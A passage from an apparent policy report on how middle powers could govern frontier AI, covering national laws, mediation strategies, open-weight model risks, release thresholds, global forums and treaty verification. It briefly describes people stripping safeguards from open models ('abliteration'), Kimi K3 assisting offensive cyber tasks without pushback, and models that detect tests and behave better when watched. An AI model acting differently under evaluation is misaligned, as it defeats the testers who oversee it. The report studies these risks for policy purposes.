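| Systemic risk assessment | A duty to assess risks to a whole system, sector or society | Sixteen jurisdictions have a provision. Only the EU and South Korea impose binding, economy-wide duties on developers. |
| Evaluation and verification | A duty to test a model or check claims about it | Outside the EU, no jurisdiction has a binding duty on a model's developer. |
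| Prohibitions and monitoring | Bans on uses, capabilities or outcomes, and ways to detect a breach | Of 127 prohibitions, 90 concern uses and 24 concern capabilities. More than half do not specify who would notice a breach. |
| Serious incident reporting | A duty to notify someone after serious harm | Ten jurisdictions have no such duty of their own. Only EU law binds developers. |

None of the prohibitions takes effect at a set level of capability. This matters for safety because testers can look for a dangerous capability before release, while a regulator can enforce a ban on a use only after someone has broken it. Negotiators who wanted an international ban on models that can carry out serious cyberattacks, for example, would find almost nothing in these countries' laws to build on.

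Only the EU has binding, economy-wide law in all four areas. South Korea comes closest. Its AI law sets a threshold for training computation and binds developers, but does not create a channel for reporting serious incidents. Brazil also has binding rules, but some of them cover only one sector, such as the courts. Japan and Kenya cover all four areas with guidance, strategies and proposals, but no binding law. South Africa withdrew its draft AI policy in April 2026 and has nothing in any of the four.

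Schwab and colleagues acknowledge that they built their four areas partly from EU law, which helps explain why the EU covers them so well. They chose the jurisdictions deliberately, so the results may not apply to middle powers in general. They also left out defence and recorded what the texts require, not whether anyone complies. These limits make the comparison with the EU less fair, but they do not explain why so few of the other governments bind developers.

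Schwab and colleagues argue that governments could fill many of these gaps without waiting for a treaty. If India, Japan and Brazil each required the same test before a frontier model went on sale, a developer would have less to gain from treating Europe as a special case. A country with a small market would have little effect alone, since a developer could stop selling there.

### Mediating between rivals

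A state can act as a go-between without having a large market or a chip factory. In a paper published in January 2026, Tran tries to explain how this role could give middle powers influence over AI.

Tran starts from the point that nobody can fully explain why a large model gives a particular answer, even with access to its weights. The usual explanation techniques produce a plausible account after the fact, so people have to rely on procedures such as tests, audits and certificates. Regulators similarly approve drugs based on clinical trials, without knowing exactly how each drug works. Tran argues that this reliance shifts authority to whoever runs the procedures. The United States and China cannot reliably check each other's claims about AI, so a capable country with ties to both could certify, translate or mediate between them. Tran calls such countries "technological swing states" and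 describes three strategies, with an example of each.

South Korea's strategy is to put off choosing between the United States and China while doing business with both. More than half of its chip exports went to China in 2024, but the United States is its military ally. When American export controls threatened Samsung's and SK Hynix's factories in China, Seoul negotiated waivers that let the factories keep receiving American equipment. The waivers gave the companies time to adjust, but by mid-2025 the Trump administration was signalling that it might revoke them.

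Singapore practises selective alignment, working with the United States, China and the EU on particular tasks without joining any of their blocs. Its Model AI Governance Framework, first issued in 2019, combines international principles, technical standards and regional data rules in a form companies can use. Much of South-East Asia's data passes through Singapore's cables and data centres, so Tran expects neighbouring countries to take its certificates and audits seriously.

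India's strategy is normative intermediation, which means changing what other governments think the rules are for. Tran's main example is the 2023 G20 summit in New Delhi, where India steered discussion of AI away from security and precaution towards development and inclusion. Tran says similar language appeared in later negotiations.

The evidence for this is suggestive at best. Tran calls the paper an initial exploration, uses network theory as a way of thinking rather than a measurement, and does not claim to have shown that a country's position causes its influence. Tran presents all three cases as successes, without comparing them to a similar country that tried the same approach and failed. South Korea has the most concrete result, but it probably owed its waivers more to its chip industry than to any skill at mediation. The Singapore case gives no example of Washington or Beijing accepting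 a Singaporean certificate as proof of what the other had done. Many developing countries wanted the same language India did, so it is hard to tell how much difference Indian diplomacy made.

Open models could help a would-be mediator train its testers, as Britain's experience suggests. But the rivals would mostly want assurances about each other's closed and secret systems, which a mediator could examine only if both governments gave it access. Tran's point about opacity also weakens Surman's claim that people can make AI safer by inspecting open models, because people can have a model's weights without understanding them.

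### Leicht's case against steering the frontier

Leicht thinks that middle powers should stop trying to influence how American and Chinese companies develop AI. His January 2026 essay addresses AI safety advocates, who tend to see frontier model development as the greatest danger and so treat other governments as a way to put pressure on the countries where it happens. He counts the EU AI Act as an example of this approach. The Act formally sets conditions for access to the European market, but a company that needs that market and cannot afford a separate model for it has to change how it develops AI.

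Leicht's first premise is that pressure through regulation and international campaigns does not work. The EU's AI Act is unpopular and has been delayed repeatedly, and a developer that found a duty too burdensome could ask the US administration to intervene. Leicht doubts that the law adds much transparency beyond what California's Senate Bill 53 already requires. He considers international campaigns even less effective. He thinks most powerful decision-makers on AI have never heard of the call for "red lines" at the United Nations, which cannot force a major power to accept them anyway.

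Events since January have weakened this premise a little. The Commission got its enforcement powers on time and began using them within weeks. But Leicht predicted trouble when enforcement became burdensome, and answering the Commission's questions is not much of a burden. The first order to change or withdraw a leading American model would be a proper test of that prediction.

Leicht also argues that foreign pressure will become less effective. Rules with effects abroad work best when few people pay attention and mid-level officials can settle the details, as with the GDPR. Politicians and voters now care about AI, and the US government watches closely for foreign attempts to regulate American technology companies. He expects that even a Democratic administration would not welcome European rules for American AI.

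The November 2026 midterm elections give some reason to question this. Uuk cites a Financial Times report that Democrats won both chambers of Congress, partly because voters were concerned about AI and data centres, and that the EU has renewed its push for a global agreement. Public attention can evidently help supporters of regulation as well as its opponents. But American voters who want American rules may still object to rules from Brussels.

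Leicht next argues that campaigns to constrain American companies through foreign laws do harm. In the United States, they let opponents dismiss safety proposals as "European-style". Announcing this aim also makes Washington more hostile to treaties that might otherwise have quietly had some of the same effect. In middle powers, campaigners ask governments to use scarce influence on a global cause while those governments are worried about their own security and economies. Leicht offers this mainly as political judgement and does not try to measure the damage. The argument is plausible, although the US administration also had commercial reasons to oppose European regulation of technology.

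Leicht's main example of how far the approach would have to go is a paper by Conjecture and ControlAI, two AI safety organisations. By his account, it proposes that middle powers act together to stop dangerous AI development, backed by a threat to sabotage an ally's critical digital infrastructure. He credits the paper with honesty about how much pressure would be needed. But he thinks middle powers could not be persuaded to adopt the plan, because it gives them no way to back down and rewards any that defect. He adds that if the plan became a prominent part of safety advocacy, it would offend governments on all sides.

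The last premise is that advocates have limited money, staff and credibility, so work on AI development abroad comes at the expense of work at home. Leicht wants them to help middle powers with deployment and resilience instead. Criminals may target rich countries whose governments are slow to prepare, so those governments should fund defences against AI-assisted attacks. They also need economic plans, because AI may move income from their workers to American companies, which they cannot tax as Washington can. If some countries fall behind quickly, old conflicts may flare up and make the transition to advanced AI more dangerous.

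### Replies to Leicht

Some people in middle powers have welcomed Leicht's argument. One Canadian reader wrote that the only way to contribute to AI safety had seemed to be a highly competitive job at an American organisation. The essay described useful work at home that matched what a country like Canada can do. This response supports the claim that the field has neglected such work, though it does not show that middle powers cannot influence AI development.

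In a more cautious reply, Schwab and colleagues accept that middle powers acting alone cannot write binding treaties that constrain frontier laboratories, but think they can build the testing and reporting systems a treaty would need. They also note that judging the sceptical case properly requires knowing what laws middle powers have passed. Their own results support both sides, because most governments have put little binding pressure on developers. This means the approach has had little success, but also that it has hardly been tried outside the EU.

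*Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a 2026 call for proposals from Astralis Foundation, makes the fullest case for optimism. It offers about $10 million for research and practical projects. The foundation expects the United States or China to build the first AI systems that can automate AI research, but argues that middle powers "hold real cards" in supply chains, capital, markets, diplomacy and skilled people. It says middle powers have already made AI safer. The EU wrote the first binding rules for frontier companies, Britain created the first AI safety institute, and Singapore brought American and Chinese researchers together to agree on research priorities.

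These examples show that middle powers can start initiatives that others copy or join. They are weaker evidence of leverage in the strict sense, because of these only the EU's rules can compel a company, while the institute and the research agenda relied on voluntary cooperation. Leicht is one of the call's six advisers, so the two positions may be closer than they look. He accepts in his essay that middle powers might influence AI development again if they first became stronger by pursuing their own interests.

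### How far the criticism applies to open models

Leicht's criticism does not apply to using open models at home. A government that runs one in its hospitals or tax offices is working on deployment, as he recommends, and can benefit without Washington's agreement. Each country also benefits from shared tools and tests for public services, so politicians need not justify them as a sacrifice for the rest of the world.

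His doubts about influence apply more strongly to open models than to the AI Act. The Commission can fine a developer and order changes to its model, whereas a coalition that publishes a good open model can only hope to influence OpenAI or Anthropic through competition or example.

The risk of a backlash depends on how ambitious the coalition is. A joint laboratory that stayed a few months behind the frontier and gave its models away would carry more risk than maintaining software libraries, which does not require American companies to do anything. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Leicht argued that such a laboratory would put American defenders "on a clock", since every dangerous capability would soon be available to everyone. It would also undercut companies that need to earn money from exclusive models. No middle power's open model is close enough to the frontier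 to pose this threat yet. But even a modest coalition might annoy Washington if the State Department adopted its draft letter's line on "duplicative initiatives".

Leicht's point about public attention suggests that such a coalition might have the best chance with shared tests for products such as medical AI. These tests can spread through hospitals' purchasing, without a summit and without asking Washington to accept a foreign law. They would give middle powers some influence over the products they buy, but very little over which frontier models American companies train.

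## Whether open models undermine the rules they are meant to win

Rules that limit what AI can do depend heavily on the developer. A company that runs its own model can fix it, refuse a customer or switch the service off, and a regulator can order the company to do so. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up most of these powers. The safety objection to an open-model coalition is that its members would spread the models that are hardest to govern while asking the rest of the world to govern AI.

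### What a developer gives up

A developer can withdraw a faulty version of a closed model, but it cannot recall copies of an open one. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. In August it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) puts that model's downloads at more than three million a month. If evaluators had found a similar fault in it, OpenAI could have stopped offering the model but could not have withdrawn the copies people had already downloaded.

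Anyone who has the weights can also remove a model's safeguards. Casper and colleagues report that people have altered thousands of open text models to do this. Most people who want to misuse a model don't need the skill to alter it, since they can download a version that somebody else has altered. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, written on behalf of Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the GLM models. They add that the largest models need expensive hardware, so for now most of the risk from those models comes from well-resourced groups.

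Safeguards can also weaken by accident when someone retrains a model for an ordinary purpose. A ministry that adapts an open model to its own language may make the model less safe without noticing.

A company that hosts its own model can check who its customers are, look for signs of abuse, close accounts, and label the text and images the model produces. Once other people run copies on their own machines, the company can't see how they use them and can't reliably do any of these things.

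A regulator can achieve only a limited amount after an open model is released. The European Commission can order a model off the market, but for an open model the order would stop only the official download and the hosting companies within the EU's reach. A rule about dangerous capabilities therefore has to take effect before release and bind whoever publishes the weights.

A rule against publishing dangerous models has to bind nearly every country to work. If nineteen countries kept a dangerous model private and a twentieth published an equally capable one, people in all twenty could download it. Joint purchasing doesn't have this weakness, because a hospital's test protects its patients even if other countries ignore it.

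In late 2026 such a rule would mostly constrain China, since no middle power has an open model near the frontier. But a coalition that had spent years promoting open weights would be in a weak position to ask China for restraint. If an "Airbus for AI" ever caught up with the frontier, the rule would constrain its members too.

### Attacks with open models in 2026

On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were using software that lets AI agents carry out intrusions, much of it written for people who test their own defences. The agency thought attacks had become faster and cheaper largely because this software was easy to get and worked with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell unauthorised access to closed models (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked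 rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). One such tool, Artex, was reportedly behind an attack on the European Commission in October.

The NCSC did not say how many of the attackers used open models and how many used resold access to closed ones. It found that they were not exploiting new kinds of weakness and had gained no capability that a typical attacker lacked. Good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it saw. Three weeks earlier, officials were still saying that AI was finding many more flaws without a matching rise in exploitation, according to Martin (2026) in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*.

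Open models help attackers most plainly by making hacking cheaper. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, compares the cost of hacking tasks that both an open model and a closed model of similar skill could solve every time. In one pair, the closed Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and the open GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In another, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek's open V4-Pro cost $0.28, about a forty-fifth as much. The open models' safeguards barely hindered the testers. These were exercises, and the institute's simulated networks have no defenders, so the prices don't show what a successful attack on a real company would cost.

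The best-documented harm is synthetic child sexual abuse material. Casper and colleagues report that altered open image models have become the most common tools for making it. People are already doing this on a large scale, and the models' developers can't stop them.

None of this evidence measures how much misuse open models cause. To measure that, researchers would need to estimate how many attacks would have happened if attackers had only closed models and older tools. Tse and colleagues complain that most evaluations still don't systematically compare open models with what was available before. Better figures may take a long time, because nobody can observe what an attacker runs on a private machine.

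According to Tse and colleagues, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that the benefits of open weights may outweigh the added risk, but that it is unsettled who is responsible when somebody alters a model to do harm. An update to the previous edition, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), had judged the techniques for making open models resist misuse "immature". *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a proposal for tiered release, accepts that widespread catastrophic misuse has not happened but warns against treating that as evidence of safety. *Open-source AI and its implications for international security* (Lopez Conte, 2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute, argues that policy has not kept pace with the spread of open models to malicious groups.

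### What open models do for safety

Supporters of openness reply that researchers need the weights to make AI safer. DeepSeek's R1, for example, gave independent researchers a near-frontier model to study. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, by Thinking Machines, the American company behind the Inkling models, argues that the field knows how shallow many safeguards are only because researchers could examine open models directly. *Outlooks on Open-Source Innovation at the India AI Impact Summit 2026* (Mittal, 2026) reports an argument from the Delhi summit that closed development lets a few companies decide who may investigate their models, and so who is qualified to advise governments about them.

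This is a good argument for having some strong open models, but a weaker one for publishing every new model immediately. Researchers can do much of this work on models some months old, or on the newest ones under supervised access. Finding a flaw also doesn't remove it from the copies already in use.

Defenders use open models too. Z.ai launched OpenVuln, a service that scans code for flaws, alongside GLM-5.3, according to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026). Thinking Machines cites the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US military's research agency DARPA, in which the winners fine-tuned a model to find and repair vulnerabilities. A hospital or ministry can run such a model on its own machines without sending its code to a foreign company. This is especially valuable in the many countries that Anthropic left out of its Mythos preview.

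Whether defenders gain more than attackers is uncertain. David Chismon, a senior technology officer at the NCSC, expects attackers to benefit more in the short term because autonomous defences are not yet mature enough to rely on. Knowing about a flaw also doesn't help an organisation until it repairs its systems. The November attacks succeeded mostly against organisations that had neglected basic security.

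The remaining reply is that closed models concentrate power in a few companies and the governments with authority over them. After the June cut-off, no middle power can dismiss this concern, but open models are still just as useful to criminals. Governments that favor open models for this reason must accept some additional misuse in return for less dependence, and reasonable governments will disagree about whether that is worthwhile. Smith and colleagues also caution that openness doesn't automatically spread power, since large companies can release models selectively to strengthen their own position.

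### The marginal-risk test

Much of the argument depends on the marginal risk of a release, which is the expected harm if the developer publishes the weights minus the expected harm if it doesn't. A model that can give dangerous advice may still have a low marginal risk if people can already get the same advice elsewhere. Smith and colleagues cite research suggesting that many harms come from AI being capable and widely available, whether or not its weights are open.

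Thinking Machines applied the test to Inkling and its smaller version before publishing them in July 2026. The company first ran its own evaluations on subjects such as hacking and biological weapons, and four outside organisations then tested Inkling. Finally, the company made and tested versions of both models without safeguards, because it assumed someone else would make them too. Even these versions were no more dangerous than open models already available to download, so the company judged that publishing would add no material risk.

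OpenAI's open model, gpt-oss-120b, passed in a similar way in 2025. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that it scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge. This is less alarming than it sounds because open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well.

The answer changes when an open model offers more than people can already obtain. This can happen quickly, as scores on ExploitBench show. The benchmark measures how far a model gets in turning known browser flaws into working attacks. In the table, the scores for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 come from TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, the score for GLM-5.3 from KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), and the American average from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by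 a wide margin*.

| Model | Weights | Announced | ExploitBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Open | June 2026 | 24% |
| Kimi K3 | Open | July 2026 | 32% |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | August 2026 | 54% |
| Leading American models, safeguards off | Closed | Before late July 2026 | 76% |

Kimi K3 raised the best open score by 8 points, and GLM-5.3 raised it by another 22. Neither release added anything compared with the American models, but ordinary customers don't get those models with the safeguards off. The better baseline is what an unvetted person could get the day before the release, and GLM-5.3 added a good deal to that. Resold access and jailbreaks make this baseline higher than the official safeguards would suggest, though nobody knows by how much.

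Government restrictions on closed models increase the marginal risk of open ones. The better the restrictions keep a capability from criminals, the more the first open model to match it adds to what criminals can do. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights eleven weeks after the US government restricted Fable 5 because of its hacking skills. By Z.ai's figures, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 on a test of finding security flaws, just ahead of Fable 5's 83.8, but was still behind at exploiting them.

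Frontier models have since improved again. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the NCSC announced on 1 December that two AI models had solved the AI Security Institute's hardest simulated attack. If open models stay four to seven months behind in hacking, one with similar skills could be free to download between about April and July 2027. The institute treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare, but cautions that it doesn't predict whether open models will reproduce the latest jumps in ability.

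The test can also miss cumulative risk, because each release raises the baseline for the next one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small increases in risk can add up even if every release looks acceptable. For example, if each new model raised expected harm by 5 per cent, expected harm would be about 80 per cent higher after twelve releases. Tse and colleagues advise developers to review the cumulative trend from time to time. A regulator could go further and compare each model with what was available on a fixed date.

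By this test, middle powers' current models are easy to approve. Tse and colleagues recommend only light measures for releases well below the frontier, a category that would include Mistral Large 4 and the UAE's K2 Horizon. Openness and safety would seriously conflict for a middle-power laboratory only if its models came close to the frontier.

### Four ways to combine openness with control

Several proposals would keep most models open and restrict the few that are dangerous. A middle power can often accept these proposals more easily than it can enforce them.

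| Proposal | Could a middle power accept it? | Could a middle power enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds above which weights stay closed | Yes for now; harder once its own models or its fallback come near the threshold | On developers at home, but not on foreign ones |
| Staged release | Yes, at the cost of some delay | On developers at home; abroad only through purchasing |
| Shared testing before release | Yes, and it would gain information | It can run the tests, but needs new legal powers to delay a release |
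| Weights for trusted institutions only | Only if it helps choose the institutions | For models it controls, as long as nobody leaks the weights |

Tse and colleagues describe thresholds that sort models into three zones. A developer may publish a green model in full, must restrict or stage the release of a yellow one, and must suspend the release of a red one. The thresholds should be lower for open models than for closed ones, because nobody can add controls later. They should also depend on how well society can withstand an attack, which is difficult to apply because weights cross borders. A country with strong cyber defences might judge a model safe to publish and so make it available to attackers in countries without them.

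A rule that models above a danger threshold must stay closed would do middle powers little harm today, but it could weaken their bargaining position later. Open models would stop improving as a fallback for uses such as cyber defence, while closed models kept advancing. A government should therefore want something in exchange for accepting the rule, most obviously guaranteed access to closed models for its cyber defenders.

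Enforcement is the larger problem. A parliament can forbid its own laboratories to publish weights, but people can still download Chinese ones. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints, which most middle powers don't hold. None of the bans that Schwab and colleagues found has a capability threshold, so legislators would also have no existing ban to copy.

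Much depends on China. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source and for ensuring "security and controllability". Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, concludes that Beijing has not decided how to balance the two. It is encouraging that Z.ai, a leading developer of open models, helped write a framework that would sometimes require it to suspend a release.

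Developers could reduce the need for thresholds by removing dangerous material from the training data, since users can't easily add that knowledge later. Casper and colleagues describe one filtering method that used less than 1 per cent of the computation needed for training. Filtering has worked fairly well for biology but failed in at least one case, gpt-oss. It may not work for hacking, because repairing software takes much of the same knowledge as attacking it. Only a state that trains its own models can use this method, which gives middle powers another reason to keep a training team.

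Staged release already happens voluntarily. On 14 August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but held back the weights, saying the model had become better at finding software flaws than planned. It gave trusted partners access first, missed its own publication date, and released the weights on 28 August. Two weeks is enough time to fix a few urgent flaws in widely used software, but far too little for every hospital and town hall to install the fixes.

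Thinking Machines proposes a more gradual release. A developer would first let a small group use the model on the developer's servers, then open that service to the public, and perhaps let customers fine-tune the model there before publishing the weights. The sequence need not end in publication, but the company has not yet specified what evidence would make it stop. Without a rule for when to stop, the stages would only delay publication. A middle power could write such a rule into law for its own developers. It could also refuse to buy models from foreign developers that skipped the stages, although people could still download them.

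Shared testing suits middle powers better than any other option because they have the means to do it. A forum already exists in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which met in Seoul in July, according to UK AISI. But testing alone doesn't stop a release. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 helped with offensive tasks "without pushback" in a British and American test. Moonshot still published the weights within days, according to *Kimi K3 Assisted Offensive Cyber Ops ‘Without Pushback’* (Callahan, 2026). To prevent this, the testers would have needed legal power over Moonshot, a Chinese company, or a group of buyers large enough that Moonshot would wait for their approval.

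The tests would have to cover versions without safeguards, as Thinking Machines' did. Tse and colleagues add that models increasingly detect when someone is testing them, which makes a reassuring result harder to trust.

The last option is to share the weights only with trusted institutions. CFG's *Can open weight models ever be safe*, a European proposal for tiered release, suggests that some future weights might go only to verified users for approved purposes. Middle powers will care who gives the approval, because if it is an American company or the US government, the arrangement recreates the dependence that the June cut-off exposed.

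They could avoid this by owning the model together. Mark Brakel's "CERN for AI" would suit this, since it doesn't require publishing the weights. Each member would have to guard the weights closely, because a single leak would make the model permanently open. Start-ups, independent researchers and states outside the group couldn't download the model, so the members would give up most of what Mark Surman and other advocates of open source want from a coalition.

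## Obstacles to a global framework

Like most limits on frontier models, a rule against publishing dangerous weights works only if nearly every country accepts it. The fifth premise is that middle powers can use their combined influence to create a framework that broad. By the end of 2026, governments had many forums for discussing one, but none of these forums had authority over the United States or China.

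### The bodies that exist

Governments have held four AI summits. At Bletchley Park in England, in November 2023, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. In Seoul, in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks and set limits on the risks they would accept. The consensus had weakened by the Paris summit of February 2025, where the United States and Britain refused to sign the closing statement. New Delhi hosted the fourth summit in February 2026, and Switzerland will host the next in 2027.

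The host of each AI summit chooses its theme, so the "Safety Summit" of 2023 became the "Action Summit" in Paris and the "Impact Summit" in New Delhi. The series has no permanent staff, and nobody is responsible for checking whether governments and companies kept the promises they made at the previous summit.

The United Nations now has two AI bodies. Its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who wrote their first report in three months, according to Xinhua's *国际社会呼吁构建包容普惠的人工智能治理体系* (2026). The General Assembly asked them for evidence relevant to policy but not for policy recommendations. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) describes it as the first forum under a General Assembly mandate where all governments can discuss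 AI governance together. It meets again in New York in May 2027. The Assembly has authorised no meetings after that, while the panel has a three-year term, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), a summary of a July discussion among experts.

China founded the World AI Cooperation Organisation (WAICO) in Shanghai on 16 July. Twenty-nine countries, including China, signed the founding agreement. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists WAICO's aims, such as keeping AI "beneficial, safe and fair", but mentions no power to inspect a developer or punish a member.

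Middle powers made two joint statements in the autumn. On 21 September, twenty governments and the European Commission issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They want companies to test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They also want UN members to "explore" creating an institution that could set standards, help with verification and bring states together when AI reaches agreed levels of capability. The signatories included Kenya, South Africa, Singapore, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates, as well as rich democracies. A 21st country had joined by the next day, but Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, noted that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not, though France joined later.

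On 9 November, nine governments and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). They committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, and agreed to share testing tools and publish non-sensitive results in a standard format. Developers promised ways to shut down models "within their control", which doesn't cover other people's copies of open weights. The declaration also supports the benefits of open weights while acknowledging the danger of "abliteration", a technique that removes a model's tendency to refuse requests. It sets no deadlines or penalties, and CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that it lacks means of enforcement, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

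| Body or statement | Who takes part | What it can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits | Governments and companies that the host invites | Collect declarations and voluntary pledges | No staff to follow them up |
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | Assess the evidence | No policy recommendations |
| UN Global Dialogue | All governments, with companies, researchers and civil society | Compare national approaches | No power to make binding rules |
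| WAICO | 29 founding countries | Organise cooperation and training | No hold over non-members |
| September call | 21 countries and the European Commission by 22 September | Show support for testing and a new institution | Neither leading power signed |
| Paris Declaration | Nine governments and nine companies | Develop shared tests and incident reports | Voluntary, with no deadlines |

### Washington's refusal

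Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" for controlling AI, and that he intended to promote the technology rather than restrain it, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). The next day, the Security Council held a meeting on AI at France's initiative. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science and technology office, told the meeting that rapid progress at the frontier was no reason to pause, as Xinhua's *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (2026) reports. He had made much the same argument to the Council a year earlier.

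The US administration objects less to testing AI models than to anyone else controlling the testing. Brookings describes an executive order of June 2026 under which developers can voluntarily give the federal government up to 30 days' access to a model before release. The order rules out mandatory licensing. The government's testing centre, CAISI, also has agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. The June cut-off showed that officials will use compulsion when they think it necessary. An international body with its own powers would restrict the government's freedom to choose between voluntary and compulsory measures, so the administration has a reason to oppose one even when it shares the safety concern.

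The United States signs international texts that suit it. At a late-June summit of Pax Silica, its supply-chain group, it and 34 other countries signed a statement in favour of a "pro-growth approach" to AI. Fewer countries had signed the September call when the Dutch government published it.

There was no sign of a reversal by early December. The United States stayed out of the Paris Declaration, although Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft signed it. The Democrats' victory in the midterm elections makes domestic legislation more likely, but the president still conducts foreign policy, and a treaty would need the consent of two-thirds of the Senate.

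American companies are more open to international rules than their government is. At the Security Council, OpenAI's Sam Altman asked for common standards for measuring what models can do and for fast reporting of incidents. Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and systems for states to verify compliance, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Their openness helps middle powers get access and information, but it doesn't let them bypass US government restrictions, because the companies would obey an American order that conflicted with a promise made in Paris, as Anthropic did in June.

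The two leading powers, the United States and China, could also reach an agreement between themselves. Trump visited China from 13 to 15 May 2026, and Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) credits the meeting with a more pragmatic approach to AI. The experts in Brookings' discussion expected little of substance from the General Assembly unless the two countries first cooperated on specific problems, such as how to respond to incidents involving open-weight models. Such cooperation would be a real start on global rules, but middle powers would probably see the terms only after the two countries had settled them.

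### China's separate institutions

China is much more supportive of global governance at the UN. At the Security Council meeting, its ambassador, Fu Cong, called on the international community to strengthen cooperation and to give development and security equal weight. But China has also set up its own organisation, based in Shanghai and outside the UN system (China Economic Review, *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations*, 2026). The founders include Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil, Venezuela, Ethiopia and Cameroon, but India did not join.

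WAICO's supporters see it as a complement to the UN. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the signing and called the organisation a "natural development" of an initiative Xi Jinping proposed in 2023, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Xi promised 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years. These places may be more useful to a government with few AI specialists than another declaration on frontier AI.

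The experts at Brookings' July discussion were less impressed, noting that few high-level figures had signed, that no Western country and few African ones took part, and that there were no clear commitments. Some suggested that China had done more to build other countries' capacity by releasing open models than through diplomacy. If so, the countries that benefit most do not need to join anything, since a ministry in Jakarta, for example, can download Kimi K3.1 Pro whether or not Indonesia belongs to WAICO.

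WAICO makes a single global framework harder to build. Several experts worried that WAICO and Pax Silica would together deepen the split in AI governance between the United States and China. They also thought the two powers might support different standards for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. If each side's companies built to their own standard, a middle power would face a choice between American and Chinese standards, as it already does with chips and cloud services.

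Middle powers need China in any global framework for open models, because Chinese companies publish most of the best ones. A framework without China could cover Anthropic and OpenAI completely and still do nothing about the weights people download.

### Checking who complies

Arms control works best when violations are easy to detect. Inspectors can weigh uranium, and satellites can photograph missile silos. Satellites can also photograph the large data centres needed to train frontier models, but the images don't show what the chips are computing.

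A treaty might limit training runs to 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's law. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, an advanced chip would need about 2.9 million days to reach that limit, so 100,000 chips would need 29 days and 10,000 chips would need 290. Inspectors who knew how many chips a country had could rule out a huge secret run, but they would have much more trouble ruling out a slow one at a modest site or one split between several sites. The treaty's members would also have to keep lowering the limit, because better methods reach the same capability with less computation.

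A limit on capability avoids that last problem but brings others. Testers need to know that the company uses the model they examined, since it might keep a stronger one for internal work. A model may behave better when it detects a test. Fine-tuning takes few chips, so a developer could give the model the forbidden skill after it passes inspection. Inspectors with enough access to rule all this out might learn trade or military secrets, which gives governments a reason to keep them out.

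Open weights make it fairly easy to check claims about what a model can do, and testers can compare digital fingerprints of the file to see whether they have the same version. But inspectors cannot follow the copies, so promises about how people will use the model are close to impossible to check.

Amodei's proposed ban on AI-made biological weapons has a discouraging precedent. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already bans biological weapons, and almost every state belongs to it, but it has no inspectors. Talks on adding an inspection system collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. Compliance with a narrow agreement on AI could be just as hard to verify, even if states signed it readily.

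Middle powers could contribute more to verification than to most other parts of a framework. The firms that sell lithography machines, memory and finished chips know who bought them, so the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan could help inspectors count chips. This would use their place in the supply chain without threatening to cut off anyone's supply. Inspectors would still need American and Chinese consent to enter the data centres.

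### What UN bodies can't enforce

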